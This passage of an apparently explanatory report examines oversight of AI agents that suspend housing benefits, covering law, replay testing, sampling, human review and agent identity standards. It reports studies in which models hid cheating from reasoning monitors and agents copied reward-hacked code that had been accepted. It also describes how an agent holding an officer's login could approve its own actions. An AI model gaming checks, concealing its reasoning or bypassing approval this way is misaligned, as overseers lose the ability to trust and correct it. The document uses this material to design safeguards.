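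An officer has to make any decision rated level III, but people can disagree about the rating. An office could rate a suspension level II, as short-term and reversible, because it can always repay the money. A tenant evicted in the meantime would reasonably rate it level III.

The EU's AI Act instead attaches duties to listed uses. Its Annex III includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to reduce or revoke them, so the housing agent would count as high-risk in an EU city. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, summarises draft European Commission guidelines under which human involvement doesn't affect this classification. Under the draft, several systems whose joint output influences one decision also count as a single system. A provider can claim an exemption, on its own judgement, for a system that only prepares an assessment and doesn't materially influence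 its outcome. The claim would be weak for an agent that recommends suspensions.

| | Canada's directive (text before June 2025) | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The department documents the system's decisions | The system logs events automatically |
| Human role | A human makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Trained people with authority oversee the system, but the Act does not reserve the decision for them |
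| Explanation | How and why the department reached the decision | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Challenge | The department tells the person what recourse exists | Complaint to a supervisory authority; appeals depend on other law |

The EU's logging and oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that enters service before December 2027 can stay exempt for longer if its design doesn't change significantly. That exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The Omnibus gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only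 one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

It is less clear whether the right to an explanation applies yet. The European Commission's *Article 86* describes it as a right against the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation using the system. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces the wording, which entitles people significantly affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations". The Omnibus did not postpone this article, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the classification rules now start in December 2027. A tenant could argue that Annex III already lists the use, and an office could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

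EU data protection law offers a firmer basis in the meantime. Legal opinion moved towards reading a right to explanation into it, according to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. This right covers only fully automated decisions, so it might not apply to the city's suspensions if an officer approves them, although a court could disagree if the officer approved everything without looking.

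### The agent's written reasoning

Even without a legal duty, the office will want to know why the agent recommended a particular suspension. Many models write out intermediate steps before they act, and the log may contain this text or the Provider's summary of it. Reading it takes little time and can reveal a plain mistake, such as a reference to the wrong tax year. The text is weaker evidence that nothing else influenced the recommendation, because the model generates it like any other text and may leave out something that affected the result.

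*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. Models were given the same questions with and without a hint pointing to an answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to an agent bought in 2026, but an office could run the same test on its own agent.

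Training can make an agent's reasoning text less reliable. Vaid (2026) describes two such findings in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Baker and colleagues (2025) used a monitor that read models' reasoning and penalised signs of cheating during training. Under strong pressure, the models kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that concealment also arose when training penalised only the final actions, and carried over to new tasks. An office should therefore ask its Provider whether training rewarded or penalised the reasoning text.

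In most appeals, the reviewer can decide whether a suspension was justified by checking the facts and the rule directly, so it matters less if the agent's account of its reasoning is unreliable. The account matters more when the reviewer suspects that something irrelevant, such as a tenant's surname, affected the result, but it is least likely to help in those cases.

### Replaying the run

In a replay, the reviewer gives the agent the stored file again and observes what it does. The agent must receive the tax data as they stood at 10:02, not today's data, and the reviewer must disconnect the payment system so that the replay does not suspend anyone.

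Even with identical inputs, an agent may act differently from one run to the next. The model produces text one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "suspend" a probability of 0.9 and "ask" 0.1, about one run in ten will choose "ask", and the queries and letters that follow will differ too.

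Engineers can make the software always pick the most probable token, but some variation usually remains. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers process requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding determines which one the software picks. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent one prompt 1,000 times to a model set to always pick the most probable token and received 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. An office that rents its model can rarely make this change, and its provider may have replaced the model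 since the original run.

Because an agent can respond differently to the same input, reviewers learn little from replaying a decision once but can learn more from replaying it a hundred times. If the agent recommends suspension in 98 of those replays, the recommendation was stable. If it does so in 55, the tenant's rent depended largely on chance, which reviewers could not have learned from the log of the original run. One replay is enough for the service that decides whether to allow a tool call, because it follows fixed rules.

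### Changing one fact

Replays also let the reviewer change one fact and see whether the outcome changes. The figures below are invented.

| Version of the file | Suspensions recommended in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As stored | 96 |
| This year's earnings in place of last year's | 3 |
| Different surname | 95 |
| Different landlord | 71 |

Last year's earnings clearly drove the recommendation. The surname made no visible difference, though an effect of a few percentage points could go undetected in 100 runs. The drop from 96 to 71 is too large to be chance, so the landlord's identity influenced the agent even though it is irrelevant under the benefit rules. The agent might never have mentioned this in its written reasoning.

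The test covers only the facts that the reviewer thinks to change. It can also mislead when either of two facts would have been enough for a suspension, because changing either one alone leaves the outcome the same and makes both look irrelevant. Some changes make the file contradict itself, such as adding a payslip from an employer that isn't in the tax data, and the agent may react to the contradiction instead of the changed fact.

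Vaid used this method to check agents' stated reasons. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. They could see a teammate's forbidden code, labelled "accepted", and many copied the approach, often citing the acceptance as their reason. Vaid then added one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the acceptance did influence the agents, as they had said, but it was far from a complete explanation of why they copied.

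Results for one model may not hold for the next. When Vaid added a note admitting that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% in the OpenAI model gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% in gpt-5.6-luna. The housing office would need to repeat its tests whenever the Provider changed the model.

### What a sample can establish

To estimate how often its agent is wrong, the office has to draw cases at random and have an experienced officer decide each one afresh from the documents. Explaining single cases doesn't reveal the error rate, and appeals are a poor guide to it because many tenants never appeal.

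Suppose the officer checks 299 random suspensions from a large pool and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%, and it would be smaller at higher error rates. The officer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. A single error among the 299 cases would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%.

The same sample is nearly useless for finding rare faults. If a fault affects one case in 10,000, a sample of 299 cases has about a 3% chance (1 − 0.9999²⁹⁹) of including at least one example. Raising that chance to 95% would take almost 30,000 cases. If the office suspends 12,000 payments a year and exactly one has the fault, an officer would have to check 11,400 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. Random sampling is therefore a poor defence against a fault that someone has hidden, for example by making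 it affect only one bank account.

The conclusion also depends on the officer who checks the cases. If that officer misses half of all errors, a sample with no errors found supports only the conclusion that the error rate is below about 2%. An officer who checked Robodebt cases against the scheme's own rule could have passed every one of them. A lawyer should therefore check part of the sample against the statute itself.

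Targeted samples help when the office suspects where errors might be. Suppose 600 of the 12,000 suspensions concern tenants with weekly wages, and the agent gets 10% of those wrong but no others. The overall error rate is 0.5%, and a random sample of 299 has a 22% chance of containing no errors. A sample of 50 from the weekly-paid group has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one. Other good targets are the first cases after a change of model, suspensions that an officer approved within seconds, and cases that involved the agent's payslip program. The office must keep these samples out of its overall estimate because it chose cases that were more likely to contain errors.

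To catch a former contractor who steers the agent towards one landlord's tenants, the office has to compare how often the agent reviews each landlord's tenants. The Government of Canada likewise advises departments to check whether an agent's outcomes differ across groups.

Such comparisons need enough cases. A gap between suspension rates of 6% and 3% could easily arise by chance in two groups of 100, but would be unlikely to arise by chance in two groups of 1,000. A real gap may still have a lawful cause, such as more irregular earnings in one group, so it shows the office where to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination.

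The office may lack the data it needs to check for bias, because data on ethnicity, health and similar characteristics have special legal protection. Under the Omnibus, an organisation that uses AI may process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not suffice. It must protect the data and delete them afterwards. The provision has applied since July 2026 but does not require anyone to look for bias.

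### Human review as a limited resource

An officer who reviews each suspension before it takes effect can prevent errors that sampling would find only after tenants have lost money. Reviewing 12,000 suspensions a year at ten minutes each takes 2,000 hours. For one officer working 250 days a year, that is 48 files a day, or eight hours without a break. If an office gives this work to one person who also has other duties, each review will be much shorter than ten minutes, whatever the office's procedures require.

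Even with enough time, people may follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the share fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and 45% among very experienced ones.

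This effect may be weaker in public offices. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. The civil servants showed no such pattern, but they took part soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually careful. None of these experiments reproduces the conditions of an officer who has approved 48 mostly sound recommendations a day for months.

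*Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports the views of two US officials who spoke at an event in October 2026. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department lacked the staff and contract support. He said agents should instead do the work and report back, with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a well-protected network. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans involved.

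Rojas is right that a rule protects no one if nobody has time to follow it, and the arithmetic above supports this. But the safeguards Rojas proposes limit which systems an agent can reach, so they would not reveal that an agent with the correct permissions had stopped a payment because of last year's earnings.

There are reasons to require review of suspensions even if officers don't catch most errors. The statute may require an officer to decide, and an officer can exercise discretion or telephone a tenant whose file looks odd. A tribunal can also question the officer. Review also limits how fast harm can spread. If officers can approve only 48 suspensions a day, a faulty update on Monday can affect at most 240 tenants by Friday evening, while an agent acting alone might affect thousands overnight.

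These arguments apply mainly to actions that hurt people. The Government of Canada recommends a confirmation step whenever an agent changes official records, unless the likely impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. It also asks departments to plan how to staff the reviews and deal with reviewer fatigue. The housing office could let the agent restore payments by itself and have its officers review only suspensions.

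The public body could also divide the 2,000 review hours unevenly, spending five minutes on each of 10,800 simple cases and 55 minutes on each of 1,200 difficult ones. The agent should not sort the cases, because it would then choose how much scrutiny its own work received. Sorting them by fixed criteria would be safer, with some simple cases moved at random into the longer review.

The office can test whether review works by planting recommendations it knows are wrong. If officers stop 30 of 50, they catch about 60% of errors of that kind. Officers can also decide some claims without seeing the agent's recommendation. The Government of Canada suggests doing this occasionally to compare performance, and the practice may also keep officers from losing the skills they need for review.

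### AI agents as reviewers

A second AI agent could read all 12,000 files at little cost, and Vaid's experiments suggest that such a reviewer can be accurate. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read 172 submissions that involved cheating and approved only one. It ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed, so sharing a model did not prevent it from detecting this kind of cheating. An office would also need to know how often a reviewer rejects sound work, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also catch all the cheating.

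Accurate review did not stop the cheating from spreading. The rejected code stayed in a record that later agents could read, and 59 of the 172 who saw it also cheated. Seeing an accepted cheat had a much stronger effect. Only 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat broke it, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An automatic check that could not distinguish cheats from real solutions had accepted the cheats.

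The housing office could create similar conditions by accident. Suppose its agent must ask tenants for an explanation before it proposes a suspension, but the software only checks that the explanation field has been filled in. One agent writes "none given" without asking, the software accepts the entry, and the case is added to the examples that other agents consult. Those agents might then learn that asking is unnecessary. A reviewing agent that consulted the same examples could learn this too, and would then approve the cases it was supposed to stop.

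Vaid tested only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most of the 17 experiments, so the 94% figure does not predict how benefits agents would behave. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. But Hu and colleagues (2026), whom Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An office therefore can't rely on a model's brand or its results on other tasks, and should test its agents together as well as alone.

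The experiments suggest how to keep a checker independent. It should work from the original documents and the legal rule, and reach its own conclusion before it sees the agent's recommendation or earlier approvals. Each case should start in a new session. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%.

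The check should also come before the officer approves the suspension. When an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat that had no label, 20% of agents went on to cheat, compared with 82% when the same warning was about a cheat labelled "accepted". Vaid recommends withholding that label until work has passed hidden tests. In the housing office, invented claims with known correct answers could serve as the hidden tests, as long as the agents can't tell them from real claims.

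Checking the agent's decisions with a model from a different Provider may add protection, but only if the two models make different mistakes. If the agent gets 10% of difficult cases wrong and an independent checker misses 10% of those errors, 1% of difficult cases will pass both with an error. If both models misread the same kind of payslip, the figure could be close to 10%. The office can't tell whether the models make different mistakes by counting how often they agree, since they also agree when they share a mistake. Officers should therefore spend some of their time reviewing a random sample of the cases that both models approved.

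## Linking an agent to the office responsible for it

When a reviewer finds that a suspension was unlawful, someone has to restore the payment, correct the agent and answer to the tribunal. The log helps identify that person only if the entry "payment suspended" links to a particular agent, and that agent links to the office that gave it the power to suspend payments. Computer systems make these links with accounts, keys and tokens. Engineers designed most of these tools for employees, who keep one account for years. But an agent may run for only minutes, act for several parties within one task and pass work to other agents, as Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out.

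### Three facts behind the word "identity"

"Identity" can mean which agent acted, on whose authority it acted, or who answers for the result. Suppose the city's agent, registered as HB-07, queries tax data under the tax office's legal power and suspends payments under the housing office's. The head of claims review answers for both actions. A reviewer who has only the registration number can't tell which legal power the agent used or who is responsible for what it did.

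*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) separates authentication, which confirms who or what an entity is, from authorization, which determines what it may do. Its scheme ties each agent to "a specific human user". A public body also needs to link that user to the office responsible for the agent, because the employee who starts an agent usually has no personal power to stop a benefit. That power belongs to the office and stays there when the employee leaves.

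The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it an existing account, either an employee's own login or a service account, which is meant for software and is often shared by several programs. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people now commonly give agents their personal or work credentials. The table compares what a reviewer could learn about the suspension in each case.

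| Question | Shared service account | Officer's borrowed login | Agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Any program that uses the account | None, apparently: the log names the officer | HB-07, version 3, run 5518 |
| On whose authority? | Whatever the account permits to all its users | The officer's full permissions | The housing office, for the claims on today's list |
| Who answers for it? | Perhaps the engineer who created the account | The officer, who may know nothing about it | The head of claims review |

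An agent that uses an officer's login makes the record false, not just incomplete as a shared account would. The agent may also be able to get around the city's approval rule. If HB-07 is logged in as an officer and can open the approval screen, it can approve its own request, and the log will show that an officer approved it.

An agent can also obtain a login by asking for it. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, has a feature that lets an agent request more information from its user. NIST warns that an agent could use this feature to ask for a password and then act as that user. The protocol's guidance advises against using the feature for sensitive information, but an office would be safer with an approval screen that cannot accept passwords.

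### From registration to withdrawal

An agent's identity should begin with a registry entry, made before the agent receives access to anything. For HB-07, the entry would list its purpose, Provider, model and tools, the legal power it uses, its owner and the date of its next review. The agent's software then creates its own public and private keys, and the city issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to HB-07. SPIFFE, a framework for giving identities to running software, can automate this step. Its companion program SPIRE checks properties of the running software before issuing an identity.

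It is less obvious when a changed agent counts as a different one. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity tied to verifiable claims, such as the signature of the agent's current code and model. Other systems would check these claims at every critical operation. Under this proposal, if the Provider replaced the model on Monday night, HB-07 could not suspend a payment on Tuesday until someone had approved the new version. An office that rents its model can verify the model's signature only if the Provider shares it.

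If HB-07's identity changed with every update, it would be hard to find everything it did over two years. The city could therefore keep one permanent registration number for it and record the version and the run separately. A tribunal could then search by number, and an engineer could search by version to find the suspensions that a faulty version proposed.

The owner should be a person who holds a particular post and has the power to stop the agent. Suppose the head of claims review leaves on 31 March and the successor starts on 1 May. If the registry lists only the current holder, a suspension on 12 April will later be attributed to the successor, who had not yet started. The registry should record each holder's name and dates in the post. The city could also refuse to renew the agent's permissions while the post is vacant, which would force someone to accept responsibility during the gap.

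Permissions should expire quickly because many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, without contacting the issuer. If the city withdraws HB-07 at 10:00, a token that lasts until 18:00 would still work for eight hours, while a ten-minute token would stop working by 10:10. A payment service could instead check every token with the issuer, but then suspensions and restorations would both stop whenever the issuer was offline. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a digest of responses to a NIST request for information, lists Okta and Cloudflare among the companies that want revocation at machine speed.

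To withdraw an agent, the city has to revoke its certificate, stop its sub-agents and scheduled jobs, and close its accounts in other systems. SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across systems, lets one change in the registry reach the tax database and the payment service. The city must keep the registry entry and the public key after the withdrawal in case of a later appeal.

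### Comparing the registry with what is running

A registry omits any agent that nobody registered. To find these agents, the city needs other evidence, such as network traffic to AI providers, invoices, lists of programs running on its servers, and accounts in the payment system's records.

Suppose a city finds 12 agents in its network traffic and 10 in its invoices, with 8 appearing in both, for a total of 14. Its registry has 13 entries, 11 of which match agents it found. The other three agents it found are running without registration, and the city should suspend their access until an owner comes forward. Two registered agents show no activity, and the city should find out whether they are dormant, retired or working under another account.

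The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many agents both sources missed. Network traffic picked up 8 of the 10 agents found through invoices. If those 10 are typical, traffic probably picks up about 80% of all agents, so the 12 it picked up would imply a total of about 15, one more than the city has found. With such small numbers the estimate is very uncertain, and it fails if some agents are missing from both sources for the same reason. For example, an employee could run a free model on an office laptop, which would produce neither an invoice nor traffic to a provider. NIST notes that agents running locally under a user's account make a central inventory hard to maintain, so the city would also have to inspect the software on its laptops.

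### A delegation chain for one suspension

Suppose the housing office gives HB-07 a list of 120 claims to review on Monday. HB-07 may not contact the payment service directly, so it passes approved suspensions to PX-3, a sub-agent that handles only those. The city's identity service issues a signed token for each step. Each token identifies a subject, the party whose authority is being used, and an actor, the agent using it.

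| Step | Issuer | Subject | Actor | Scope | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office to agent | City identity service | Housing-benefit office | HB-07 | Read the claim, query tax data, read the payment record and suspend the payment, for 120 listed claims | 18:00 |
| Agent to sub-agent | City identity service | Housing-benefit office | PX-3, on behalf of HB-07 | Read the payment record and suspend the payment, for claim 4471 | 10:40 |
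| Sub-agent to payment service | City identity service | Housing-benefit office | PX-3, on behalf of HB-07 | Suspend the payment, for claim 4471, once | 10:33 |

HB-07's token covers four actions on each of 120 claims, or 480 combinations of action and claim. The sub-agent's token covers two of these combinations, and the token that reaches the payment service covers one. The identity service must ensure that no token holder can pass on a power it does not have or make that power last longer than its own. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the three sets of combinations and e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the expiry times, this means S₃ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ S₁ and e₃ ≤ e₂ ≤ e₁.

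The officer approves the suspension of claim 4471 at 10:30. HB-07 sends its token to the identity service and requests a narrower one for PX-3. The service confirms that the approval exists and that HB-07 holds both permissions, then issues the narrower token. At 10:31, PX-3 exchanges this token for the single-use token and presents the single-use token to the payment service. The payment service checks the signature, actor, scope and expiry before it stops the payment. It also stores the token's serial number so that it can reject any reuse.

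If PX-3 asks to suspend claim 4472, the identity service rejects the request, even though HB-07 has that claim on its list. A reviewer can later trace the chain from the payment record back through PX-3 and HB-07 to the housing office, and use the registry to find the owner on that date. The narrowing limits what each agent can do but does not test the decision, so every token in the chain would be valid even if the officer approved the wrong claim.

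### Where existing standards lose the chain

OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most such tokens, lets one program use another with limited permissions and without the user's password. OpenID Connect adds a standard way to state who the user is. Both work well for a single step, such as letting an app read a person's calendar. But when software logs in as itself, the token typically names only the software, not the office whose authority it uses.

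OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an extension from 2020, supports steps like those in the table, in two forms. With impersonation, the new token names only the subject, so the reviewer can't tell HB-07's actions from the office's own, as with a borrowed login. With delegation, the token also names the current actor and can list earlier ones. But earlier actors are listed for information only, and services must not base access decisions on them. A payment service that follows this rule would accept a token from PX-3 even if the city had withdrawn HB-07 a minute earlier. The extension also lets the identity service decide whether a new token must be narrower than the old one.

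HB-07 could bypass the exchange by giving PX-3 its own token. The payment service would then attribute PX-3's requests to HB-07, which has permission for 120 claims, and would have no record of PX-3. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) prevents this by tying a token to a secret key, so PX-3 can't use HB-07's token without also having HB-07's key.

Other gaps concern the content of the tokens. A traditional scope such as "write payments" can't express "suspend claim 4471". Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, can carry that detail. A draft specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the context of a request through a series of calls and narrow the authority along the way. Even then, as a reader commented under NIST's post, every permission can be valid while the run as a whole departs from what the office authorised. For example, HB-07 might use its lawful access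 to tax data to look for undeclared partners when the office had asked it only to check income.

Chains are harder to follow when they cross organisations. The tax office's own identity service may replace the city's detailed token with one that names only "the city". WorkOS, which sells login software, describes it as an unsolved problem when one agent starts another that calls a third. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST that agents expect detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing. Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) reports that no single standard for agent identity had been ratified by mid-2026. A city can build the chain above from existing parts, but it has to write and test the rules that connect them.

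### Proposals for agent credentials

South and colleagues want a third party to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular user, and that the user granted the agent the permissions it needs. They extend OAuth and OpenID Connect with a delegation credential that contains the agent's identifier and properties, its permissions, information about the user, and signatures.

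The credential can also describe what the agent cannot do. In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and gives it a video that it can't process, and the doctor overlooks the agent's warning that it didn't use all the information. A credential marked "text only" would have let the portal ask for a human review. The city could use the same field to show that an agent can't read handwritten letters.

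South and colleagues also propose turning instructions in ordinary language into precise access rules. An officer might write "review weekly-paid tenants, but leave anyone with an open appeal alone". Software would convert this into conditions on the claim database, and the officer could check those conditions before the agent starts. The check is necessary because a model could misread the sentence, for example by excluding only tenants whose appeals concern income. The paper offers a design, use cases and a legal analysis, but reports no trial of whether officers notice such mistakes.

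Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and colleagues consider the problem from the point of view of the people an agent deals with. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers on selected outputs, visible to certain parties, that link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. An "agent card" would hold further information. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) applies identifiers to single instances, such as one chat session, and compares them to the identifier of a particular Boeing 747, which can be used to look up both that aircraft's history and facts about all aircraft of its type. Similarly, a reviewer could use the identifier of run 5518 to find that run's log and the known faults in version 3. According to the paper, identifiers are most warranted for systems that make financial transactions or contact people, and the city's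 agent does both.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that identifiers need cryptographic protection against imitation. The design questions it leaves open include where to require identifiers, when they should lead to the user's identity, and how to stop attackers from using them to target particular agents. All three papers argue for identifiers, but none shows that they have shortened an investigation.

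*KYA* (Quadri, 2026), short for Know Your Agents, goes further towards working software. It describes an open-source package that keeps people, agents and service accounts in one table and gives each a trust score. The package fingerprints an agent's definition, including its instructions, model and tools, so that changes made after approval are visible. If HB-07 passes work to PX-3 and PX-3 misbehaves, the package can also count the incident against HB-07 and lower its score. This prevents an agent from keeping a clean record by passing risky work to others. The office would still need its registry to trace HB-07 to a person.

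In Quadri's tests, the package passed all 36 combinations of four database systems and nine test phases. It handled about 1,800 operations per second with 20 programs running at once, and its record chain stayed intact. It detected 89% of 1,200 simulated attacks and missed about 130. These results show that the software runs and catches many known attacks, but they don't measure how often a reviewer could trace an action to the right office.

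KYA also offers limited protection in a dispute between a tenant and the office. It secures its records with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to mark a record and to check the mark, so anyone who can verify a record can also forge one. Quadri lists tampering by a compromised operator among the threats KYA detects, but also assumes that the operator who holds the key is trusted. Quadri says that only the operator can verify records in the first version and describes outside attestation as a later upgrade. Until then, digital signatures and fingerprints of the records deposited with an outside body would serve a tribunal better.

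### NIST's concept paper and what followed

In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper that sets out a possible project for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). They took comments until 2 April.

Many of the paper's questions match problems in the city. It asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. It also asks how to limit permissions when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need, and how to tie an agent's identity to that of the human who approves its actions.

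A benefits officer may be allowed to see a tenant's claim but not their full tax record. The agent HB-07 can read both, so a summary that combines them might reveal tax information the officer has no right to see. Separate permissions for the officer and the agent would not prevent this unless the software also checked the summary against the officer's rights.

The proposed demonstration would combine commercially available products in the NCCoE's laboratories and lead to a practice guide. It would draw on OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE, SCIM and the Model Context Protocol, along with Next Generation Access Control, a standard for detailed access rules. The paper suggests office work, cybersecurity and software development as uses. It limits the first project to agents inside an organisation, excluding those from untrusted outside sources. Such a guide could help the housing office manage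 HB-07 internally but would not cover a tenant's own AI assistant.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses from across industry (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In its response, the identity company SpruceID (2026) recommended giving identity and permissions to the closed environment in which an agent runs. SpruceID's own account of the comments adds that a request for extra powers should make sense on its own, so that an approver can judge it later. The officer who approves HB-07's suspensions would then receive a request that includes the facts and the rule, instead of just an "allow?" button.

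The NCCoE has since posted a summary of the comments to an online resource hub and now takes feedback continuously. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". In its August post, which also draws on the comments, NIST criticises shared credentials, long-lived keys, broad permissions, agents that run under local user accounts and heavy reliance on human approval. As one remedy for reflexive approvals, it mentions a "flight plan", in which a person approves a set of planned actions together.

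In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. They cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). On 27 October, NIST continued its series on agents with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Harold Booth and colleagues. Galluzzo's conference session on 10 November still described the NCCoE demonstration as planned. A public body buying an agent in late 2026 can therefore use final guidance on tokens, but does not yet have a tested NCCoE example of managing an agent's identity from start to finish.

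### Proof for tenants and other agencies

Suppose a tenant receives an email from "the housing office's AI assistant" that asks for three payslips. The city's logo and the correct claim number prove little, because a fraudster could copy the logo and might have found the number in a stolen letter. The tenant can't rely on a link in the email to confirm the sender either, since the fraudster could have built the linked page.

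The tenant can check the request by signing in to the city's website at an address they already know and looking for it there. This also works for letters and phone calls, and requires no knowledge of cryptography. People without internet access need a phone number from an earlier official letter, or a counter where staff can look up the request. Ukraine's Diia.AI largely avoids the problem because people reach the agent through the state's own portal and app.

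Another agency can automate the check. When HB-07 requests earnings data from the tax office, the tax office's system sends it a random number. HB-07 signs the number with its secret key and returns the signed number with its certificate and token. The system then verifies the signature, confirms that the city issued the certificate, and checks that the token covers this request and is still valid. Because the number is new each time, an intruder can't reuse an earlier answer. HB-07 should test the tax office's system the same way before relying on the earnings data. South and colleagues argue for mutual checks using the example of a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent, where an impostor could otherwise submit false claims.

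The tax office must already know which public key belongs to the city, and internet domains are one way to establish this. The United States reserves addresses ending in .gov for government organisations, so a key published at such an address is credibly linked to a public body. According to the Technology Policy Institute, the domain company GoDaddy has proposed an Agent Name Service that would tie agents' names to domains. Where public bodies use ordinary commercial addresses, a fraudster could register a similar one and publish a valid key there.

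Legal identity can link an agent to the office responsible for it without relying on the web address. GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide system of codes for legal entities, and the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, are among the organisations working on verifiable trust and human approval for agents, according to *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026). NIST says FIDO's work on credentials that tie agents to users is still at an early stage.

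### Central registries and portable credentials

A government could run one registry of all official agents, which tenants and agencies would check whenever an agent contacted them. An agent's withdrawal would take effect everywhere immediately, and auditors could see which offices use agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, wants a common identity system for agents. He said that the government had no unified system across agencies and that pilots of identity tools would start in the autumn.

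A central registry can fail for everyone at once. If it goes offline, agencies must either refuse all agents or accept them unchecked. An intruder who takes it over can register false agents as official. Something similar happened in 2011, when an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, including ones for the Dutch government. The intruder created more than 500 false certificates, and someone used one for Google to spy on internet users in Iran. The Dutch government had to replace certificates across its services.

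A registry that answers individual queries can also be used for surveillance. Each time the tax office looked up HB-07, the registry's operator would learn which agencies were exchanging data and when. A tenant who looked it up from home would reveal that someone at that address probably had a housing-benefit case.

Portable credentials avoid these queries. The agent carries a statement signed by its office, and the recipient checks the signature without contacting a registry. *Re* (astral100, 2026), a comment on the concept paper, urges NIST to include decentralised identifiers, which the web standards body W3C has specified. A holder can create such an identifier without a central registrar, and others can look up its public keys.

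A valid signature from an unknown identifier proves only that the sender controls the matching key. Someone still has to publish which identifiers belong to public bodies, so decentralised credentials shorten the central list but don't eliminate it. A national list of several hundred cities is easier to protect and changes less often than a list of every agent those cities run. Anyone relying on the credentials must also still trust the city. Under NIST's post, a commenter from Hushmesh, a company developing a different approach, objects that every agent inherits the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it, including its administrators and handling of keys.

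Public logs, which are already used for website certificates, could be a partial remedy. Since the DigiNotar attack, certificate issuers have begun to enter new certificates in these append-only logs. The logs let a website's owner discover false certificates, though they don't prevent them. If cities logged their agents' credentials in the same way, the housing office could look for any issued in its name that it had never requested.

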